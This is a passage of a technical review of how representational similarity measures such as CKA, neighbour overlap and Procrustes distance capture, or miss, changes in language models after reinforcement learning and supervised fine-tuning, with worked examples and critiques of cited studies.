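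A small example shows how nearest neighbours can change while CKA hardly changes. Suppose 16 tokens lie on a circle in four tight groups, starting at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each group contains tokens A, B, C and D, at 0°, 1°, 3° and 4° from the group's start. A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are C and D. If training swaps the positions of B and C in every group, A's nearest neighbour becomes C, and B's becomes D.

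Every token now has a different nearest neighbour, so the overlap at k = 1 is 0. It rises to 0.67 at k = 2 and to 1 at k = 3, because each token's three nearest neighbours are the rest of its group, as before. For CKA, the symmetry of the circle makes XᵀX and YᵀY both equal to 8 times the identity matrix, while YᵀX is 4(1 + cos 2°) = 7.9976 times the identity. CKA is therefore (7.9976/8)² = 0.9994. It stays close to 1 because it mostly reflects the distances between groups, and half the tokens moved by only 2°.

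The measured overlap also rises with k, but slowly. At k = 50, about a quarter of the neighbours still differ. If reinforcement learning only reshuffled tokens within groups, many of those groups must contain more than 50 tokens. This is quite possible in long mathematical solutions, where the same symbols and phrases recur hundreds of times.

### The missing reference value

An overlap of 0.455 is hard to interpret without knowing what two practically identical models would score, and that score could be well below 1. The overlap is far above chance, since two unrelated models would share only about 0.5% of their 50 nearest neighbours among 10,000 tokens.

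In text full of repeated symbols, a token's fifth and sixth nearest neighbours may be almost equally close, so a change too small to affect any output can swap them. Replacing one of the five neighbours lowers the Jaccard score from 1 to 4/6, or 0.67, and replacing two lowers it to 3/7, or 0.43. The result for NV-ProRL corresponds to about two replacements per token, and we don't know how many of them numerical noise alone would produce.

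Ding and colleagues used the distance between networks with different random seeds as a baseline for their indices. For two checkpoints of one run, a better baseline would be the distance between the starting checkpoint and a randomly perturbed copy of it, a noise floor that PRISM also lacks. Comparing one checkpoint with itself at two numerical precisions would give the smallest difference worth discussing.

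Published comparisons of other models offer only a rough guide. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), a study of how language models relate words to one another, measured the overlap between a word's neighbours in one model's hidden states and those in a consensus of other models. The overlap was 0.51, rising to 0.56 for larger neighbourhoods, so the agreement between relatives as close as DS-Distill and NV-ProRL is not obviously high. But a consensus averages out the noise of individual models, and isolated words are easier to tell apart than thousands of tokens from similar proofs.

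Chan and colleagues call the local reorganisation irreversible because embedding training did not undo it. The overlap fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.531 at k = 50. This shows only that one kind of further training failed to restore the old neighbours. The two models also trained separately, which may have added differences. Chan and colleagues trained each embedding model with three random seeds, so comparing two seeds from the same starting checkpoint would show how much of the remaining difference comes from reinforcement learning.

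### How far the best rotation mixes neurons

Chan and colleagues check whether neurons keep their roles by examining the matrix of the best Procrustes rotation, rather than the mismatch left after rotation. If each neuron in one model corresponds to a single neuron in the other, the matrix is a permutation matrix up to signs, with one entry of 1 or −1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. If a neuron corresponds to a combination of many neurons, the nonzero entries are spread across its row.

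The squares of the entries in a row of a rotation matrix O add up to 1, so Chan and colleagues treat them as probabilities and compute their entropy. They average over the D rows, divide by the largest possible entropy, log D, and subtract the result from 1:

H_inv = 1 + (1 / (D log D)) Σᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ² log Oᵢⱼ²

This inverse row entropy is 1 for a permutation and 0 if every row spreads evenly over all neurons. A completely random rotation scores about 0.10 in the 1,536 dimensions of the 1.5-billion-parameter models.

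| Starting checkpoint and successor | Training | Reasoning traces | MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DS-Distill-1.5B | SFT | 0.108 | 0.223 |
| DS-Distill-1.5B, NV-ProRL | Prolonged RLVR | 0.161 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-4B, Polaris-4B | RLVR | 0.437 | 0.971 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a PPO-trained successor | RLVR | 0.634 | 0.992 |
| DS-Distill-7B, Polaris-7B | RLVR | 0.658 | 0.962 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-PSR | RLVR | 0.812 | 0.984 |
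| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SimpleRL-Zoo | RLVR | 0.948 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SimpleRL-Zoo | RLVR | 0.992 | 0.998 |

In their main text, Chan and colleagues describe the matrix for the prolonged run as "nearly a permutation matrix", but its score of 0.161 on reasoning traces is inconsistent with that. Converted back from the entropy, the score means that a typical row spreads over the equivalent of about 470 neurons, compared with 1 for a permutation and about 740 for a random rotation. The description fits the two SimpleRL-Zoo models. Elsewhere, Chan and colleagues single out the prolonged run as the case where coordinates drift, which is more consistent with the score.

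Even so, a score of 0.161 may not mean that reinforcement learning rotated the network's coordinates. The same two models score 0.834 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many fields, where a typical row spreads over only three or four neurons. A rotation in the weights should appear on both kinds of text.

Another possible explanation is how the matrix is built. The best rotation, UVᵀ, leaves out the singular values of XᵀY, so a direction with almost no variance shapes the matrix as much as the one with the most variance. If training changed many low-variance directions in long derivations, or if 32 documents don't determine those directions well, much of the matrix could look random while the high-variance directions stayed in place, which would keep CKA high.

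After embedding training, the same pair scores 0.864 on the reasoning traces. Chan and colleagues interpret this as two drifted models realigning, but the training objective uses only cosine similarities between the models' final vectors. Rotating all those vectors together leaves the similarities unchanged, so the objective does not directly push neurons back to their old roles. It seems more likely that most neurons had never changed roles, and that embedding training altered the small directions that had dominated the earlier score. Recomputing the entropy for the leading directions alone would test this.

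### What the embedding benchmarks show

Chan and colleagues asked whether a model trained to reason makes a better embedding model. They removed the final output step, averaged the last layer's hidden states over each text, and trained on 1.6 million examples to give related texts similar embeddings. Both models in each pair received the same embedding training.

Reinforcement learning made little difference to benchmark scores. Across four RLVR pairs and three benchmark collections, the scores within a pair differed by less than 0.5 points in 11 of 12 comparisons and by 0.67 points in the other, on code search. In the SFT control, Qwen3-0.6B scored 12 points below its base model on the multilingual collection but up to 1 point above it on the other two.

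The paper goes too far in describing the RLVR pairs as statistically identical. On BRIGHT, a test of searches that require reasoning, NV-ProRL scored 9.47 and DS-Distill scored 9.02, with a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.02. The difference matters little in practice, but seed-to-seed variation doesn't explain it.

These benchmarks show that both checkpoints are about equally good starting points for search. They don't show that the checkpoints represented text identically beforehand, because the embedding training updated all the weights and let each token use information from later tokens. The results suggest that many changes of neighbours are harmless for search, because after this training the RLVR pair had nearly equal scores despite a neighbour overlap of only about 0.5. Search benchmarks don't test whether those changes matter for writing a proof.

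### Angles, shifts and drift

Three other studies compare checkpoints in ways that respond to changes CKA ignores.

Nguyen and colleagues used the mean principal angle between the leading directions in neuron space, along with spectrum drift. Spectrum drift compares only the sizes of the directions. If σ and σ′ are the lists of singular values of the hidden states before and after training, it is

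‖σ − σ′‖ / ‖σ‖

Both measures were consistently lower after reinforcement learning than after SFT in every layer plot shown. This is weaker evidence of stable representations than it seems, because neither measure depends on which token produced which hidden state. Shuffling the rows of one matrix would leave its singular values and its leading directions in neuron space unchanged, so two models could represent every token differently and still score zero on both measures. A small angle therefore shows only that the leading directions are nearly the same.

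In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how far the average hidden state moves during training. They project the hidden states at each layer onto two principal components, average over the inputs and then over the layers, and take the distance between the points from before and after training. CKA can't detect this movement because centring removes the average before the comparison.

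In a controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, once with reinforcement learning, once with SFT on a teacher's long reasoning and once with SFT on the teacher's direct answers. On mathematics problems, the average shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning, 19.2 after SFT on long reasoning and 21.4 after SFT on direct answers. But SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high for about the same number of training steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of update size.

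On tasks that need little reasoning, shifts of nearly equal size accompanied opposite changes in performance. The shift was 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after SFT on long reasoning, but the reinforcement-learned model's average score on these tasks rose from 45.7% to 53.2%, while the SFT model's fell to 21.1%.

The shift also has no fixed scale, so figures for different models are hard to compare. Among released models, Huan and colleagues report shifts on these tasks from 0.0 for a reinforcement-learned Llama to 5,486 for an SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning usually gave smaller shifts than SFT, but a reinforcement-learned version of Qwen3-14B-Base shifted by 64.8, while two 32-billion-parameter SFT models shifted by 7.5.

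The largest reported change after reinforcement learning comes from *Beyond Fixed Directions*, in which Shaheen Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint trained by GRPO on school mathematics. For each of 400 prompts, Nabi computed 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states at the last token. This distance was 0.013 in the first layer and 0.511 in the last, with an average of 0.241.

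Much of this drift could occur with a CKA of exactly 1. If training added the same vector to every hidden state, perpendicular to all of them and equally long, each cosine similarity would fall to 0.71, a drift of 0.29. CKA would not change, because centring removes the added vector. A vector 1.8 times as long as the hidden states would produce the drift of 0.51 in the last layer.

Nabi also computed the direction from the average factual-recall prompt to the average reasoning prompt in each model. The two models' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.453, falling to 0.173 near the middle of the network. Adding one vector to every hidden state would leave this direction unchanged, so the tokens must also have moved relative to one another or rotated together. A classifier fitted separately to each model still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, but this is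 weak evidence of preserved information because word counts alone separated them with 96% accuracy.

Nabi may also have measured drift from the wrong starting checkpoint, which Nabi calls the base model. According to a model-hosting page, Featherless AI's *Qwen3 0.6B GRPO GSM8K Think* (2025), the GRPO run began from Qwen3-0.6B, which Chan and colleagues classify as an SFT successor of Qwen3-0.6B-Base. If Nabi's "base" was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the drift combines the effects of SFT and GRPO. If it was Qwen3-0.6B, this one small model changed far more than the other RLVR results would suggest.

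Cosine drift and neighbour overlap can also disagree. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) compared image networks that differed only in their random starting values, and found no positive correlation between an image's cosine similarity across two networks and its share of common neighbours. Cosine similarity matches neurons by index, and neurons with the same index don't correspond across such networks, so it should be more informative between two checkpoints of one run. The measures can still disagree there, because a token that moves together with its neighbours can keep the same neighbours even as its cosine similarity falls.

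| Measure | Can detect, though CKA does not or hardly does | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | Reshuffling among close neighbours | Rotation of the whole space |
| Neuron-by-neuron correlation | Rotation of the whole space | One vector added to every token |
| Inverse row entropy | Mixing of neurons, including in small directions | Neurons exchanging places one for one |
| Mean principal angle in neuron space | Rotation of the leading directions | A change in which tokens use a direction |
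| Spectrum drift | Growth of all activations by the same factor | Rotation of the whole space |
| PCA shift | Movement of the average hidden state | Changes that leave the average in place |
| Cosine drift | Rotation, or one vector added to every token | Changes in the length of hidden states |

### Paths through an existing landscape

Chan and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model new paths through a semantic space that pretraining had already formed, whereas SFT changes the space itself. High CKA and the transfer of linear classifiers support the idea that the large-scale structure of this space survives RLVR.

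The experiment can show whether the landscape changed, but it can't test the claim about paths. Both models in each comparison read the same solutions, written by Qwen3-32B, so they follow the same path by design, even if they would take different paths when writing their own solutions. Chan and colleagues infer the new paths from the fact that behaviour changed while the overall geometry did not.

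*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) looks at the paths more directly by mapping the hidden states along a model's solution to a few dimensions. Base models' solutions tend to stay in one area or switch irregularly between nearby ones, while reasoning models' solutions pass through separate regions in stages. However, fine-tuning for reasoning can mean SFT as well as reinforcement learning. If SFT also produces orderly paths, they are not a distinctive effect of RLVR.

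An intervention supports this interpretation more firmly. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training. They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer, a network that represents each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They used each layer's dictionary for all checkpoints, so a feature kept the same meaning throughout.

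Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change increased from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic operators, formula delimiters and breaks between steps.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened directions to the starting model's hidden states, without any reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Most of the gain came from formatting, and the share of correct answers regardless of format changed much less. At least in this short run, much of the effect of reinforcement learning came from making the model use existing directions more often.

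The local changes are harder to reconcile with the landscape picture. If a third of a token's closest neighbours change, the landscape has changed at small scale, unless most of that change is noise. Chan and colleagues suggest that RLVR brings related reasoning steps closer together. They could test this by checking whether a token's new neighbours come from related steps more often than its old ones did. Without that test, the change in neighbours could equally be a side effect with no role in reasoning.

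The pattern also holds less well after longer training, although the evidence comes from few runs. NV-ProRL's inverse row entropy is far below that of the other RLVR models, but NV-ProRL started from a model that had already learned long reasoning by imitation. DS-Distill-7B had also learned it that way, and the model trained from it scores 0.658, so the starting point alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Comparing checkpoints from one long run would be much more informative than comparing models with different training histories.

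Nguyen and colleagues do have such a series for behaviour. Their linear prediction began to fail during the extended run on hard problems. In that run, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct steadily learned to solve problems that its starting checkpoint had never solved, while forgetting how to solve easier ones. By then, training was probably no longer making only small adjustments to the starting checkpoint.

When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps after performance had apparently levelled off, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. The size of the change in hidden states was therefore a poor guide to when the model learned to solve more problems.

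## Behavioural changes that a high score can miss

Two of PRISM's models gained more than 21 percentage points on MATH-500 while CKA stayed above 0.999. A model's behaviour can depend heavily on low-variance directions and on changes confined to a few tokens, and CKA gives little weight to either.

### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues measured how much of a representation they could delete before each index responded. They ran BERT base on sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset and removed principal components from its hidden states, starting with the smallest. At each stage, they compared the reduced hidden states with the originals and trained a linear classifier to separate positive from negative sentences using only the remaining components. In the last layer, the classifier's accuracy was 80% with all components included, compared with 50% for guessing.

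Ding and colleagues counted a deletion as detected once it produced a larger distance than the average between BERT models with different random seeds.

| Index | Components deleted before detection | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | About 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | About 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | About 23 | 63% |

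By the time CKA crossed the threshold, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

CKA responds so late because its spectral form weights components by their squared variance. The surviving components are unchanged, so CKA equals the square root of the remaining share of the summed squared variances. The squared Procrustes distance is 2 minus twice the square root of the remaining share of total variance. Suppose the second component has half the variance of the first, the third has a third of it, and so on down to the 768th. Keeping only the top 23 components then gives a CKA of 0.987 and a squared Procrustes distance of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 2.

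If a layer of 4,096 neurons followed the same rule, deleting the smallest 90% of its components would still give a CKA of 0.9993, PRISM's lowest score after reinforcement learning. This is only an illustration, because the variances in PRISM's models may fall off differently and a matrix of 200 pooled texts has at most 199 components.

PWCCA detects deletions early but lacks specificity. When Ding and colleagues compared BERT models trained from different seeds, PWCCA gave a larger distance between the two models' seventh layers than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, giving a smaller distance between the two seventh layers than between layer 7 and layers 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance separated layers only when they were four or five apart.

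### Which index tracks behaviour best

The deletion and seed tests rely on intuitions about which changes matter. Ding and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that uses measured behaviour instead. From a set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference, then recorded how far each of the others was from it and how much their accuracies differed. A useful index should rank the representations by distance in roughly the same order as the accuracy differences do. The table gives the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the two orders for the language models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

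| What varies | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe on question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe on sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Probe on sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
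| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Average | | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |

CKA did best when the layer varied, and PWCCA when components were missing. Procrustes distance usually did nearly as well as the best measure and did best on average, so Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for better measures.

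The HANS result is the most relevant to reinforcement learning, because all the models started from the same checkpoint. Other researchers had fine-tuned one BERT model 100 times on MNLI with different seeds. The resulting models performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a part of HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly predicts that one sentence implies another because they share words. The indices used only hidden states from ordinary MNLI sentences, yet models with larger distances between them tended to differ more on HANS.

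This is evidence in favour of the indices, since they detected a behavioural difference without any text that provoked it. It also weakens the case against PWCCA, because some of its sensitivity to random seeds evidently reflected differences in behaviour. But CKA was the weakest of the three, and a correlation of 0.462 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. The benchmark also compares sibling models with one another, not a base checkpoint with a model trained from it.

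When both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, no index correlated well with differences in accuracy. On numerical reasoning, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero at most layers. It was also near zero for image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures, at 0.060 for Procrustes distance and 0.041 for CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these sets, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one.

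A high rank correlation would show that larger distances go with larger behavioural differences, but it would not answer the main question of how much behaviour can change at a CKA of 0.999.

### From a probe to a model that writes

CKA weights components by squared variance in any network, so it is insensitive to small components in current language models, as it is in BERT. The particular thresholds found for BERT do not carry over, because they depend on how BERT's variance is distributed. In a model with massive activations, a few nearly constant values could raise CKA's threshold even further.

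The seed baseline is also too lenient for two checkpoints of one run. With a noise floor suited to them, CKA would detect smaller deletions. Its apparent insensitivity in the BERT test is therefore partly due to the threshold Ding and colleagues chose. A fall in CKA from 1 to 0.99 is easy to measure, and it is informative if unimportant changes never cause a fall that large.

Other differences suggest that the BERT test understates how much behaviour can change while the score stays high. Ding and colleagues fitted a new probe to the remaining components after each deletion, so the probe could adapt. The later layers of a language model keep their weights, so the same deletion would probably do more damage. A probe also makes only one decision per sentence, whereas a reasoning model chooses thousands of tokens in a row, and each choice affects the later ones.

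Reinforcement learning also seems to strengthen existing directions more often than it deletes them, as Du, Tang and colleagues found with their sparse autoencoders. The BERT result shows that CKA can miss the loss of useful information, but a reasoning-trained model may not have lost any.

### Small changes and long answers

If the two most likely next tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in the hidden state can reverse their order. The rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

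Rounding errors alone can change a model's output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran identical weights in two 16-bit number formats and always chose the most likely token. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 59 of 100 mathematics answers differed. The median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where those answers split, compared with 5.9 at matched points in answers that agreed. The rounding error accumulated over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish the two groups, so the split depended on the gap between the top two logits rather than on how far the hidden states had moved.

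Longer answers have more room to diverge. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied only the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. More than 90% of the MATH-500 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B diverged across the 12 configurations. On AIME, the length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length.

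CKA between two runs of the same weights on the same text should be extremely close to 1, so near-identical hidden states are compatible with entirely different answers. But rounding differences between the runs tip close decisions in both directions, so their effects largely cancel on average and the model's general tendencies stay the same. With 64 sampled answers per problem instead of one greedy answer, the standard deviation of the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy across configurations fell from about 9 points to 0.4.

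Reinforcement learning can change similar decisions in the same way every time. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two reinforcement-learned versions on the trained models' answers to AIME problems. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions in the SimpleRL version and more than 83% in a version trained with DAPO, an algorithm that allows larger updates.

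The Qwen Pilot Team then had the base model write each answer but let the trained model choose the token wherever their probabilities clearly differed. Substituting about 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to SimpleRL's 25%. In the reverse experiment, 29 tokens from the base model were enough to lower SimpleRL's accuracy to 8%. The DAPO version had reached about 45%, and it took 280 tokens to reproduce that gain and 173 to erase it.

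Accuracy changed gradually as the number of substitutions grew, so no single token was decisive. Most of the substituted base-model tokens looked reasonable to a human reader. Even where the two models clearly disagreed, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same kind of recovery, and finds that choosing positions by the change in a token's log-probability requires the fewest replacements. However, the Qwen Pilot Team's experiment has to run both models at every position to find where they disagree. The count of 38 tokens therefore understates the trained model's contribution, because that model also determines where to intervene.

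Changes this sparse hardly affect an index that pools all the tokens in a text. Suppose training leaves 98% of the hidden states unchanged and replaces a random 2% with unrelated ones that have the same overall spread. The covariance between the two models falls to 98% of its previous value in every direction, so CKA is about 0.98², or 0.96. If the replacements instead have a correlation of 0.95 with the originals, CKA is 0.998.

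### How a rare choice becomes a common one

Small changes in probability also compound over an answer. Suppose a model sometimes reconsiders after a sentence, writing a word such as "Wait". Suppose also that an answer has 100 sentence breaks, and that the chance of reconsidering is the same at each break and independent of the others.

| Chance of reconsidering at each break | Answers with at least one reconsideration |
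|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 18% |
| 2% | 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87% |

Both models almost always continue without reconsidering at any one break, but an answer contains many breaks, so reconsidering at least once is unusual for the base model and normal for the reinforcement-learned one. If a typical reconsideration catches a mistake, this difference could raise accuracy considerably. In real answers, the chances of reconsidering at each break are not independent, since one doubt often leads to another, but the effect does not depend on exact independence.

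A very small change in hidden states could raise the probability of "Wait" from 0.2% to 2%. This increase multiplies the odds by about ten, which means raising the word's logit by about 2.3. Suppose the last layer has 4,096 neurons with typical values around 1, so that a hidden state has a length of about 64, and the output weights for "Wait" have a length of 1. Moving the hidden state by 2.3 in the direction of those weights, less than 4% of its length, is then enough.

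If one token in 20 is a sentence break and the hidden states previously had a variance of 1 in this direction, CKA at that layer would stay above 0.999. A token-by-token comparison of output probabilities would reveal the change, provided it included sentence breaks.

### Reasoning skills and the rule for using them

A model that reconsiders more often may have learned how to reconsider, or it may already have had the skill and rarely used it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They use "reasoning mechanism" for an operation such as checking a result or backtracking, and "heuristic" for the rule for when to use it. They tried to rebuild the reasoning model from its base model using constructive model diffing, a method they presented at ICML in 2026.

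1. They average the reasoning model's hidden states over each sentence it writes, and train a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories.
2. For each category, they train a vector that makes the base model produce that kind of reasoning when added to its hidden states about 37% of the way up the network. A small extra network sets the strength.
3. The base model then writes an answer. Wherever its next token would differ from the reasoning model's, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's hidden state, and the program adds that category's vector to the base model.

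If this hybrid performs as well as the reasoning model, the base model already had the mechanisms and lacked the heuristic. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models the hybrid closed.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
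| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | SFT | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill 8B | SFT | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill 14B | SFT | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | SFT | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

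Venhoff and colleagues summarise this as 76% recovery for reinforcement learning and 11% for SFT. The 11% appears to include QwQ-32B, since the four SFT models alone average 8.5%. The fairest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where both models started from Qwen2.5-32B and scored 96–98% on MATH-500. The hybrid recovered 59.8% of the gap for the reinforcement-learned model and 14.8% for the SFT model.

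The hybrids for the reinforcement-learned models received a vector at only 5–12% of tokens. Removing any one component of the method greatly reduced performance. In tests on the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the category at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

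These results support the view that reinforcement learning mostly changes when a model uses its skills, but they don't prove it. The hybrid needs the reasoning model running alongside the base model throughout to decide when to intervene. The vectors are also trained on the reasoning model's tokens, so they may encode some of what it learned. For the two larger reinforcement-learned models, about half the gap remained on the harder problems, and new mechanisms might explain it. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that low recovery for SFT could mean their vectors missed changes that another method would have found.

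If the interpretation is right, it helps explain how behaviour can change while geometry does not. The directions that represent checking or backtracking stay in place, so CKA detects no change in their arrangement. Only the hidden states at decision points need to move, and these are a small share of the rows CKA compares.

The standard protocol has both checkpoints read the same fixed text, which makes it harder to see that the trained model writes "Wait" more often. Once the text contains "Wait", both models may represent the backtracking that follows in much the same way. The trained model's greater tendency to write the word appears only in the representations immediately before it. This could explain why comparisons on long reasoning traces still give high CKA.

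An index such as CKA can miss an effective change by construction, because it centres the activations and so ignores a constant vector added to every hidden state at a layer. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train only one such vector per layer. On GSM8K, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as full reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.6% to 73.8%, compared with 78.9% for full reinforcement learning.

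Centring removes the constant vector added at the first layer, so linear CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA with the original model are all exactly 1 at that layer, and the Procrustes distance is 0. The effect of the vector on later layers varies between tokens, so their similarity scores can fall.

Much of Qwen's rise from 0.6% probably came from learning to put answers in a box, because Sinii and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in that format. Venhoff and colleagues, who graded answers with another language model, measured 51.9% for the same base model on GSM8K. The Llama result is better evidence of what a constant vector can do, because that model could already answer two-thirds of the problems in the required format.

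### Agreement that stops before the output

Two models can also have high CKA in some layers and low CKA in others. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 instruction-tuned models from 8 families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this "decision point" and 0.274 after it. The gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

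The decision point is a layer in the model, not a position in the written answer. Usama and Chang recorded hidden states only at the last token of each problem, so their result does not cover the reasoning that follows. The figure of 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with the average CKA of 0.917 that they report for deep layers in the same paper.

They then tested whether the information the models shared affected their answers. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66% of the time on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed only 1.5% of answers, but this test covered just the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, removal changed 5.5% of answers.

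Usama and Chang conclude that models can share information about correctness without using it. The evidence is consistent with this, but a probe only three points better than guessing may have found little of that information. If so, removing the directions it found would have little effect even in a model that relied on the information.

Other results in the study suggest that high CKA is not a reliable sign of shared reasoning. Pairs of models scored 0.951 on problems where they gave different answers and 0.906 where they agreed. Usama and Chang use ordinary CKA, which is biased upward when there are fewer inputs, so different numbers of problems could explain part of this gap. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models, which suggests that much of the similarity between models comes from their architecture or from the same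 bias.

The findings above concern separately trained models, not successive checkpoints of one model. A reinforcement-learned model inherits its late layers from its starting checkpoint, and PRISM found no comparable drop in CKA in those layers. The findings from separately trained models are useful for comparing such checkpoints mainly as evidence that a model can represent something without acting on it.

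### What a high average guarantees

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA measures how well two models agree when a simple linear readout extracts information from each. This is a better justification for CKA than geometric convenience.

Describe a task as a list z of target numbers, one for each token. The task might be to mark every token in a faulty step with 1 and every other token with −1. A linear readout is a weighted sum of neurons, Xw. Choose w to make the readout match z as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The best w is then proportional to Xᵀz, and the readout is proportional to XXᵀz. Doing the same for the second model gives YYᵀz. The agreement between the two readouts is their dot product:

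zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz

The average over many random tasks whose targets are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 is the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ, the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the corresponding averages for each model with itself gives CKA exactly. With a penalty on the size of the readout instead of the weights, the same calculation gives the mean squared canonical correlation.

A CKA of 0.9993 therefore means that, over random tasks, linear readouts from the two checkpoints agree almost completely. This agreement is relevant to what the next layer can use, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs. The score is strong evidence that reinforcement learning has not scrambled the information that is easiest to read.

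However, the guarantee covers only the average across tasks, and tasks do not contribute equally to that average. A readout with a penalty on large weights responds most to the directions with the most variance. A random task involves a little of every direction, so the highest-variance directions dominate its readout.

A particular task can depend entirely on a small direction. In the earlier ten-direction example, where CKA was 0.9991, a task's targets might follow one of the nine small directions in the original model. A linear readout would then recover the targets perfectly from the original model and not at all from the trained one, so the two readouts would have zero agreement. Similarly, a model's accuracy may depend heavily on one task, such as marking the faulty steps in a proof, and not at all on random tasks, most of which assign meaningless numbers to tokens.

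Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for the task on which two models agree least. If K and L are the models' Gram matrices, the lowest agreement is the smallest eigenvalue of (KL + LK)/2. This value fails as a safeguard when there are more tokens than neurons, because some pattern of targets is then unrelated to anything the second model represents, and the lowest agreement is zero or less even for two identical models. Harvey and colleagues suggest choosing a fixed set of relevant tasks as a possible alternative.

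Procrustes distance has a stronger proven guarantee. If the distance is small, the average difference between readouts must also be small. The reverse holds only when the difference between the two Gram matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions. This makes Procrustes distance the stricter measure, which is consistent with its earlier response in the BERT test. But it also bounds only an average, so it can miss a change on a single task.

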